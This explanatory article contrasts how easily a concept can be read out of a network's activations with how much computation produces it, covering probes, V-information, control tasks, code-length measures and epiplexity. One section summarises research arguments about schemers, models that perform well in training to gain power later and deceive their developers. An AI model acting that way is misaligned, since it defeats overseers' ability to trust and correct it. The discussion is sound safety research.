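# Readout Complexity and Computational Cost of Learned Representations

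## What is the difference between reading a concept out of a network and computing it?

Readout complexity and computational cost are two measures of how simple a concept is inside a neural network. Readout complexity is how hard it is to recover the concept from the numbers the network has computed by a given stage. Computational cost is how much computation the network used to encode the concept in those numbers. People use the word "simple" for both, and also for description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in the network's parameters. These three measures can differ widely for the same concept. The differences matter for research on how networks work internally, and for a dispute in AI safety about whether training tends to produce models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

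### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to what the developers want, and the weights are then fixed. The trained network takes an input in numerical form, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and processes it in stages called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the numbers the layers compute are called activations. The network computes new activations for each input using the same weights.

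Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design in which each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write a layer in a form equivalent to this:

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l stands for the activations after layer l. The term a_l comes from an attention step, which mostly moves information between positions in the text, and m_l comes from a feed-forward step, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. h_l is therefore the encoded input plus everything the steps up to layer l have added. So if a concept is easy to find in h_l but was hard to find in the encoded input, some of those steps made it easier to find.

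Barez and colleagues use "concept" to mean a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". To distinguish a concept from what produces it and what reads it, we use notation slightly adapted from Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

- x is the input.
- f_l is the part of the network that runs from the input up to layer l, and h_l = f_l(x) is the set of activations it produces (just h, where the layer does not matter).
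- c is the concept, and c(x) is its correct value for the input x: yes or no for "this photograph contains a lion", a number for "how many words this sentence has".
- g is a decoder, a function that takes h and returns an estimate of the concept, so that g(h) is close to c(x).

A probe is a decoder that a researcher trains. The researcher runs the trained network on inputs for which c(x) is known, records the activations at some layer, and fits g to predict the concept from them. The most common kind is the linear probe, g(h) = s(Wh + b), where fitting sets W and b, and s turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each class or value. A more expressive probe replaces the weighted sums with a small neural network.

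The concept can be something the network was not built to output. In Belinkov's example, the network classifies text as positive or negative, while the probe looks for parts of speech. Belinkov traces the method to 2015 studies of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied it to image networks and compared probes to thermometers because probes can be placed at many points at once without changing the network.

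### Three quantities that go by the name of simplicity

An account with 400 entries and their total on the last line illustrates the difference. The entries are the input x, the clerk's addition is f, the finished page is h, and the total is the concept c. Computing the total takes f 399 additions, but the readout g only has to copy it from the last line. If the last line is removed, the entries still determine the total, so no information is lost, but g now has to do the 399 additions instead of f.

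The readout complexity of a concept at a layer is how large or expressive the decoder g must be, or how much training data it needs, to recover the concept from h_l to a chosen accuracy. It depends on the layer and on which decoders we count as simple, but it doesn't include the computation the network used to produce h_l.

The computational cost of a concept is the amount of computation in f_l that goes into producing it. One can measure it in operations, in serial steps (those that have to wait for one another), or in the size of the circuit, meaning the subset of the network's components that together produce the concept. A single forward pass produces many concepts at once, so the total computation in f_l is a poor guide to the computational cost of any one of them. Running f_l and then a working g computes the concept, so the minimum computation needed is at most that of f_l and g together,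 and may be far less.

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something, such as a program, a concept or a goal. A clerk's rule for totalling an account, "add up every entry", stays four words long however many entries there are, although the work of adding grows with each one. A longer description can sometimes reduce the work. A book listing the total of every possible account would spare the clerk all the adding, but it would be too large to store. In a network, the weights contain the description, while the work takes place during the forward pass and leaves its results in the activations. Description length is still somewhat ambiguous for networks. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings writers give to a "simple" algorithm in a network. It can mean that an equivalent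 program in an ordinary programming language would be short, or that the network uses few weights, roughly counted, to implement the algorithm.

Ordinary information theory does not help to tell reading from computing, as Alain and Bengio pointed out when they introduced their probes. Its standard measure, mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A result called the data processing inequality guarantees that this amount cannot grow as a signal passes through successive layers:

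I(c; h_(l+1)) ≤ I(c; h_l)

The last layer contains no information about lions that wasn't already in the pixels. Yet a person can spot the lion in a photograph at once and would get nowhere with the same file printed out as raw code. Alain and Bengio make this point in a caption: "Computational convenience matters. Not just entropy." (Entropy is information theory's measure of uncertainty.) V-information, a later refinement, measures only the information that decoders from a chosen family V can extract.

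Alain and Bengio also measured the effect in ResNet-50, a standard network for sorting photographs into categories. They fitted a separate linear probe after each of its sixteen main blocks to predict the category. On images held back from the fitting, a probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step. The 99% figure makes the network's improvement look somewhat larger than it is, because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by pooling each channel over the whole image, which left the input probe with three numbers and the last probe with 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over the six blocks that have 1,024 channels each. Those blocks cannot have added information about the category, but they did further computation on the image, which changed the form of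 that information and made it easier for a linear probe to read. The probes measured this fall in readout complexity, but not how much computation each block did to produce it.

Whether the network uses the concept is a separate question from all three quantities. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing. The researcher trains the probe after the network is finished, so a good score shows that the activations correlate with the concept, but not whether the concept plays any part in the network's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between the information one could decode from a system and the information that its later stages do decode. It gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity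 predicts how people categorise the object. A good score also doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe will also succeed on a large enough set of random, untrained features.

### Schemers, and two arguments about them

These distinctions matter because behaviour alone cannot settle which rule a network has learned. Two networks can give identical answers on all the training data and different answers afterwards. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), an edited talk by an AI safety researcher, describes a network that learns to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. A rule about colour and a rule about shape both fit the training examples perfectly, but they disagree once the colours are swapped. Hubinger says networks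 always learn the colour rule. The tendency of a training process to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is its inductive bias.

Hubinger worries about a model that behaves well in training for the wrong reason. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Usually it wants that power to pursue a goal that extends beyond the training episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. For example, a schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run might write excellent code for its developers so that they deploy it without changing its goal. Many writers call the same thing "deceptive alignment", though definitions vary. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term for a system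 that pursues a long-horizon goal it knows is different from the one people want, and deliberately disempowers humans to achieve it. Carlsmith defines a schemer by why it performs well in training rather than by what it does to people, so that definition also covers a model that waits for an opportunity and never gets one.

During training, a successful schemer behaves just like a model that sincerely wants to do the task, so predictions about which of them training will produce must be based on something other than behaviour. Two arguments do this, and they support opposite predictions.

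One argument is that if training leans towards simple solutions, it favours schemers because their goals can be simpler. A model that performs well because it wants what the developers want must have a particular goal, possibly a complicated one, whereas almost any long-term goal, including many simple ones, gives a schemer a reason to perform well.

The other argument is that training disfavours schemers because they have to do more reasoning. A schemer has to work out that doing well now serves its goal later, and it has to keep checking whether to start acting differently. A model whose only goal is to do the task can skip this reasoning. This would put schemers at a disadvantage if training favours solutions that need less computation, or if the extra reasoning interferes with the task.

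Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, still list both arguments among the considerations that could affect which motivations a model ends up with. Their comparison is a little different, because the schemer's main rival is a model that seeks reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. They say that both models need few parameters (weights) to represent their motivation, but that only the reward-seeker skips the extra reasoning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. How much simplicity favors the schemer therefore depends on which model it is compared with.

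A member of Hubinger's audience conflated complexity with compute, suggesting that a deceptive model must be strictly more complex because it has its own goals and also has to model the training process. Hubinger answered that it need not be more complex but does have to use "strictly more compute", and that one must distinguish weights from activations. On this view, the deceptive model's weights don't have to spell out the goal its developers want it to have. The model works that out from its general knowledge of the world whenever it needs to, and the result appears in the activations. Its description stays short, but it does more computation when it runs. Carlsmith is less sure that complexity and compute can be separated so neatly, because the extra reasoning may need weights of its own.

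A probe might detect a concept as easily when the model computes it anew on each run as when the weights store it in full. Probes are the most common tool for finding concepts inside networks, but they may not bear on either argument. That depends on whether each argument is about readout complexity, computational cost or description length, and on whether a successful probe measures that quantity.

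## How is ease of readout measured?

How easily a concept can be read depends on the set of decoders considered, so measuring ease of readout requires specifying which decoders are allowed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines V-information, a measure of information that depends on the allowed decoders. Other measures track the decoder size, training data or number of bits needed to read the concept.

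### V-information

The definition is based on how well a decoder predicts the concept's value. The decoder assigns a probability to each possible value, and its penalty is −log2 of the probability it assigned to the correct one. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives 0 bits.

V is the predictive family, the set of decoders that may play. Each decoder f in V accepts either the activations h or an empty input ∅, and returns probabilities for the values of c. Xu and colleagues add one condition. Whatever probabilities some decoder in V can return, V must also contain a decoder that returns them for every input. Linear probes meet this condition, because a linear probe with its weights W at zero ignores the activations. The definitions are:

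H_V(c) = inf over f in V of E[−log2 f[∅](c)]

H_V(c | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log2 f[h](c)]

I_V(h → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | h)

E is the average over inputs, and inf is the lowest value that decoders in V can reach or approach. The V-entropy H_V(c) is the smallest average penalty without the activations, and H_V(c | h) is the smallest with them. V-information is how much the activations reduce the smallest average penalty, H_V(c) − H_V(c | h).

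V-information has two familiar special cases. If V contains every possible function, V-information is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear functions that predict a number with a fixed margin of uncertainty, it is the R² of linear regression (the share of variance explained), scaled by how much the target varies. V-information is never negative, and it is zero when the activations and the concept are independent. Unlike mutual information, it can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, cryptographers rely on functions that seem easy to compute and very hard to reverse. If V contains only fast decoders, the input of such a function gives a lot of V-information about the output, but the output gives very little about the input.

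Mutual information cannot measure ease of readout because it allows the decoder unlimited computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with enough computing power could decrypt it, so by mutual information the encrypted text is exactly as informative as the plain text. But for any realistic family of language-processing programs, the encrypted text has close to zero V-information about the message's topic, for example, and the plain text has much more. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which every sentence is assigned a different whole number. That number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, but it would be impractical to work from.

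V-information does not obey the data processing inequality, which prevents mutual information from increasing as a signal passes through the layers. A layer can increase V-information by computing something that lets the decoders in V predict the concept better.

### An example with two bits

Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the concept c be their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network adds one hidden unit, r = ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

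| a | b | c = a XOR b | r | a + b − 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the hidden unit, the activations are just (a, b). They determine c completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now let V be the linear probes, which compute a score z = w1·a + w2·b + w0 and turn it into a probability that c is 1, with a score of zero meaning 1/2. The scores of the two inputs where c is 1 add up to w1 + w2 + 2·w0. So do the scores of the two inputs where c is 0. No choice of weights can therefore give the "1" cases a higher average score than the "0" cases. Since the logarithmic penalty punishes a confident mistake more than it rewards an equally confident correct answer, the best linear probe gives every input a probability of 1/2. Its average penalty is 1 bit, the same as without the activations:

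I_V((a, b) → c) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

With the hidden unit, the activations are (a, b, r), and the last column of the table shows that a + b − 2r equals c. A linear probe can now use the score z = k(a + b − 2r − 1/2). With k = 10, it assigns a probability of about 99.3% to the correct answer for every input, for an average penalty of about 0.01 bits, and larger values of k bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. So H_V(c | a, b, r) is 0 and the V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because r is a function of a and b and so adds no information.

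The example also shows that accuracy and V-information can disagree. A linear rule that guesses 1 unless both bits are 0 is right in three of the four cases, so it reaches 75% accuracy even though the activations have zero bits of linear V-information. Those three correct guesses can't lower the average penalty, because any increase in confidence that reduces the total penalty on them raises the penalty on the fourth case by at least as much.

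The same structure appears in a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, in an experiment described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time when classifying stones as black or white, but reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers when classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. A stone's colour is in effect an XOR of two bits, whose stone it is and which colour is to move, so a linear probe could read both bits easily but not the colour. Readout complexity therefore depends on exactly how the researcher defines the concept, as well as on the layer and the decoders.

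Researchers estimate V-information by training a probe and measuring its average penalty on new examples. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of an estimate from a finite sample. For typical families, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and it is larger for richer families. The bound assumes that the probe is the best decoder in V for the sample. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Checklist* that training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding that decoder.

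### Control tasks

If V contains small neural networks instead of linear probes, a decoder could compute the XOR from a and b itself, so its success would be only weak evidence that the network had computed it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammatical information doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

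Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with parts of speech as the real task (45 possible tags). A linear probe on the first of ELMo's two context-sensitive layers got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe could learn nearly any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about what ELMo had made available. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off some of a probe's units during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

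The test can also change which layer looks best. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict parts of speech because most words are nearly always used as the same part of speech.

Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the rule that each word keeps a single label. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the paper says the best model for the task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. This made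 it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. Activations that make words easy to identify will help any probe with the control task, so control accuracy reflects the activations as well as the probe. The difference between ELMo's two layers also suggests this.

Researchers still use control tasks, which can catch real errors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 probes with one or more hidden layers across six language models and twelve tasks. It counted an answer as decodable only if the probe did well enough and beat its control by a set margin. Without the margin, six cases would have counted as decodable even though the probes had only memorised labels. All six came from a task about the colours of objects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the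 idea to a different shortcut. It trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will produce a success when a researcher transplants them. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat this control.

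### Taking out what the input already gives

Hewitt and Liang left open whether the first layer of ELMo held more grammatical information or just made words easier to identify. Hewitt and colleagues returned to the question with V-information, to measure what a layer adds beyond a baseline, here the word embeddings before the network adds any context. Probing the layer and the baseline separately and subtracting the results can understate what the layer adds. If a layer held the correct part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love" and had lost it for all others, the difference could be negative, even though the layer provides the information the embeddings lack.

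Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe sees B together with the layer's activations, and the other sees B with zeros in their place. The difference between their penalties estimates conditional V-information:

I_V(h → c | B) = H_V(c | B) − H_V(c | B, h)

With linear probes and plain subtraction, ELMo's first layer gave 0.20 bits of information about broad parts of speech beyond the embeddings, and its second layer gave 0.16. Conditional probing raised these figures to 0.22 and 0.20, halving the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, ordinary probing had suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the embeddings decays, and that the rest persists much deeper into the network. For sentiment and for the names of people and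 places, conditioning did not change the trend.

The same formula works on datasets. Zhang and colleagues used a small language model as the decoder to measure how much information tweets carry about whether they are hate speech, offensive or neither. The full tweets carried 0.649 bits about the label and the offensive words alone carried 0.563, so a model could do most of the task by spotting those words.

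### Counting the effort in bits

V-information depends only on the best decoder in the family, not on how many examples are needed to find it or how simple it is compared with the others. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also account for these two factors. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the correct labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe lets her compress the labels, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total number of bits must include the probe in some way.

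The variational code charges for the probe directly. Alice sends its weights and then whatever Bob still needs to correct its predictions. The weights cost less if they can be imprecise without harm. In symbols, where α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and β is the distribution Alice ends up with after training:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E over θ from β of Σ log2 p_θ(c_i | h_i)

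The KL term measures how far β has moved from α and is the description length of the probe. The other term is the description length of the labels given the probe.

In the online code, Alice sends the labels in batches and never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. She and the receiver then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to compress the next batch. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat this at 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to the whole dataset. The later batches take very few bits if the probe can learn the task from a few examples, but if it needs most of the data, Alice has already sent many bits by the time it does well.

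Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting known for low selectivity. ELMo's layer 0 holds its context-free word vectors. Each cell shows the result for real tags, then for random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random (%) | Variational code, real / random (kilobits) | Online code, real / random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
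| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1 the accuracies differ by less than 6 percentage points, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. On layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random labels, so its selectivity is negative, but the code is still shorter for the real ones. The two codes agree closely even though one accounts for the size of the probe and the other for how much data it needs. Voita and Titov conclude that both reflect the strength of the regularity linking activations to labels. They also found that code lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy did not.

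"Description length" here means the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. It measures readout, not the number of bits needed to specify the concept in the network's weights. A concept could have a short code in Voita and Titov's sense because a long and elaborate set of weights had already made it easy to read out.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found a weakness in this approach and in ordinary accuracy. Both depend on how many labelled examples the researcher happens to have. Let L(n) be the average penalty, on new data, of a probe trained on n examples. Ordinary probing reports one point on this curve. Mutual information corresponds to the far end, for a probe expressive enough to use unlimited data. The online code is essentially the area under the curve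 up to n:

code length ≈ L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n)

Which of two sets of activations looks better can then change with n. Whitney and colleagues show this with parity, which is XOR extended to many bits. The label says whether an odd number of ones appears in certain fixed positions of a string of, say, 20 bits. One representation is a single bit that equals the label 90% of the time. The other is the raw string. From the noisy bit, a decoder gets 90% accuracy at once and can never do better. From the raw string, a decoder that knows the label is a parity can solve a system of equations for the positions. It does poorly with ten examples, and with thirty it has the exact rule with a probability above 99.9%. A researcher with ten examples would prefer the noisy bit, and a researcher with a hundred would prefer the string. (A linear probe would get nothing from the raw string however many examples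 it had, for the same reason as with two bits.)

Whitney and colleagues therefore ask the researcher to choose in advance a tolerance ε, the penalty at which the task counts as solved. Their ε-sample complexity is the smallest n for which L(n) is at most ε. Their surplus description length adds up the amounts by which L(n) exceeds ε. Neither measure depends on the size of the dataset, as long as it is large enough for the probe to reach the tolerance. If ε is below the lowest penalty achievable from the noisy bit, a probe can solve the task from the raw string but never from the noisy bit.

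### Should probes be small or strong?

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue against combining a probe's complexity and accuracy into one number. Every code length depends on a choice about how to weigh the probe's complexity, and one can always favour some probes over others by changing the distribution α. They instead train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form a frontier for each set of activations. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it, though Pimentel and colleagues advise reporting the whole curve as well.

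One measure of a linear probe's complexity is the rank of its weight matrix W, which is roughly the number of independent directions in the activations that the probe uses. Another is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of W. For other probes, complexity can be measured by training the probe on shuffled labels and testing how well it memorises them.

The results of Pimentel and colleagues imply that someone who cares only about keeping probes simple should prefer a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the word, over BERT's activations for labelling parts of speech. The word alone is nearly enough to determine its part of speech, and no code makes the word easier to read. Pimentel and colleagues call this result nonsensical and blame both the task and the measure. When the probes had to work out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, they did far better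 with representations from context-sensitive models than with codes that only identify words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which Pimentel also led, argues for using the strongest probe available. It treats a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between activations and a concept, so a weaker probe gives a worse estimate. Another, more practical argument for strong probes is that a network may hold a concept in a form that no linear probe can read. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure better than comparable linear ones in several languages.

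But the data processing inequality limits what the strongest probe can reveal. Under mild assumptions, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The strongest probe therefore measures a property of the sentence, and one would get the same answer without the network. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, accept this conclusion and say that the earlier analysis left out the limits on data. Their replacement measures the information a learner could extract after seeing N labelled examples. This measure can be negative when N is very small, as when BERT's high-dimensional activations led the learner to overfit and predict worse than if it had ignored them. As N grows, the measure approaches V-information for the learner's family of decoders.

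The argument for strong probes holds for detecting whether information is present, but not for measuring how easily it can be read out. To test whether a concept is recoverable at all, the family V should be as large as the data can support, and the failure of a small probe proves very little. Measuring how much work remains for the decoder requires a V small enough that the probe cannot do that work itself. Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form in which the network holds the concept, and they decline to name a correct family.

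Current advice leans towards small probes. Barez and colleagues recommend in their 2026 survey that researchers use the least expressive probe that will do, report control tasks, compare with probes on random representations, and be cautious when a linear probe fails and a neural network succeeds. They see two explanations for such a case. The activations may hold the concept in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing it from other things. Lee and colleagues want claims about linear readout to be specific enough to test. On their definition, a concept has a linear representation at layer l if some W and b satisfy

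E[loss(W·h_l(x) + b, c(x))] ≤ ε

for a stated model, layer, concept, distribution of inputs, loss and tolerance. A claim in this form can be false, while the loose claim that networks represent some concepts linearly hardly can.

### Explicit information

Philosophers have proposed a similar idea. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, asks what it takes for a system to hold information explicitly rather than implicitly. Information could count as explicit if an identifiable part of the system stands for it (the structural view), or to the degree that it is easy to retrieve (the process view). An ordinary dictionary and a rhyming dictionary can contain the same words with the same pronunciations, but finding the rhymes for "light" takes one look in the rhyming dictionary and a search through every page of the ordinary one. On the process view, rhymes are explicit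 in the rhyming dictionary and only implicit in the ordinary one. *Explicitness with psychological ground* defends an intermediate position that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

Neuroscientists often call information "explicit" if one further plausible stage of neural processing could extract it, according to *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different fields think about representation. A linear decoder is a common stand-in for that stage. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain an object's identity, but not explicitly, because the brain has to process them much further before a linear decoder could extract it. Baker and colleagues note that a linear decoder may be too weak a stand-in, since single neurons can compute non-linear functions, or too strong, since real neurons connect to only a few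 others and could not form a weighted sum of the whole population's activity.

The review separates four properties of an internal state: it carries information, the information is relevant to the system's goals, the format is usable, and the system actually uses the information. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in an easily decodable form, even if the texture doesn't help the rat find the food and the information doesn't affect where it goes. V-information, code lengths and the other measures of readout concern how usable the format is. Usability also depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its contents only for those who have the key.

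### What the measures leave out

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing mechanisms in language models, describes probing as treating the model as a frozen feature extractor. All these measures treat the model that way, starting from pairs of activations and correct labels and scoring how well a decoder can predict the labels from the activations, or how few resources it needs to do so. If two networks produced identical activations for every input, but one performed a thousand times as many operations, V-information, selectivity, code length, the Pareto frontier and sample complexity would be the same for both.

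Hewitt and colleagues say that a network does useful "work" on its input when it makes a property more accessible. A rise in V-information from one layer to the next measures how much more accessible the property became, but not how much computation that took, so it is an unreliable gauge of how complex a feature is. In the XOR example, a single hidden unit raised the V-information from 0 bits to 1. Decrypting a message also raises it. Someone with the key can decrypt the message quickly, while someone without it may need an enormous computation, but both end up with the same plain text, so the rise in V-information is the same.

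## How can the cost of computing a concept be measured?

A given increase in V-information does not correspond to a fixed amount of computation, so computation must be measured separately. Theoretical computer science has several exact measures, but they are hard to apply to a trained network. Practical methods mostly count the parts of the network needed to compute a concept, or the number of layers it takes for the concept to appear.

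### Circuits and programs

A Boolean circuit consists of gates, each of which computes one bit from one or two others. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth, or number of serial steps, is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

The parity of 16 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A circuit can compute it by XORing the bits in pairs, then XORing the eight results in pairs, and so on. This takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 gates in 4 serial layers, or a depth of 4. No circuit of two-input gates can use fewer gates or layers. Each gate merges at most two signals into one, so combining 16 bits takes at least 15 gates, and the output of a circuit of depth d can depend on at most 2^d inputs. A chain that adds one bit at a time also uses 15 gates, but its depth is 15.

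These numbers depend on which gates we allow. Suppose a gate can read all 16 bits and test whether at least k of them are 1. Sixteen such gates, for k = 1 to 16, output t1 to t16, and the parity is t1 − t2 + t3 − … − t16. This circuit has only two layers, including the final sum, but it has 272 connections, compared with 30 in the XOR circuit. The units of a neural network are more like these gates than like XOR gates, because each computes a weighted sum of many numbers. How hard a concept seems to compute can therefore depend on whether we count units, connections or layers.

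A circuit handles inputs of one length, whereas a program can handle any length. The formal version of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program p that makes a universal computer U output x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that any given formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which nobody can use it to prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. Leading AI models contain terabytes of information, so we can't hope to prove that a model's weights can't be described much more briefly.

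Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, and a short program can be extremely slow. Suppose someone encrypts a message with a 128-bit key, the only way to break the cipher is to try every key, and each try takes about a thousand (2^10) steps. One program tries keys until the result reads as English. Another already contains the key. Say the first program is 1,000 bits long and the second is 1,128 bits long because it includes the key.

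| Program | Length (bits) | Running time (steps) | Length + log2 of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the key | 1,000 | 2^138 | 1,138 |
| Contains the key | 1,128 | 2^10 | 1,138 |

Kolmogorov complexity favours the search, which would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. The last column is the quantity in a measure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

Kt(x) = min over p of { |p| + log2 t(p) }

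where t(p) is the running time. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. This is a natural exchange rate, because a program that lacks one bit of the key has to try both values, which doubles its work. On Levin's measure the two programs tie.

Charles Bennett's logical depth keeps length and time separate. It considers only programs within s bits of the shortest and takes the running time of the fastest:

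depth_s(x) = min { t(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

If the search program is the shortest program that recovers the message from the encrypted text, the message has a depth of 2^138 steps when s is below 128. The depth is only 2^10 steps when s is 128 or more, because the program with the key then qualifies. A string of random bits is shallow because its shortest program just prints it, and a string of zeros is also shallow. Logical depth is the closest of these measures to the amount of computation needed to produce something with a short description, but it can change enormously with s.

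### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues limit the computing time of the observer instead. Let X be random data, and consider only programs P that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. P* is the program that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the program and then the data:

P* = argmin over P of { |P| + E[log2 1/P(X)] }

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log2 1/P*(X)]

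S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string, so the string has a short description and therefore low Kolmogorov complexity. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the string has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

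A practical heuristic for estimating epiplexity is to train neural networks on the data and measure the area between the loss curve and the final loss, much as Whitney and colleagues add up a probe's excess penalty. A more rigorous method encodes a student network's training on samples from a teacher network, but it is typically two to ten times slower.

Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Given a first row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later, for each of three rules. They soon learned rule 15, which produced little epiplexity or entropy. They made no progress on rule 30, which produced maximal entropy and no epiplexity. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, which produced high epiplexity.

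Epiplexity is the length of the best description for an observer that can't do much computing. It differs from both the length of the shortest description of the process and the amount of computation needed to run it, since all three rules are tables with eight entries and running any of them for 48 steps takes the same number of cell updates. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which stable and moving objects emerge from a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules, because it can simulate everything, but one with little time does better by also learning the kinds of objects and how they behave, even though this takes a longer program.

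### The fixed cost of a forward pass

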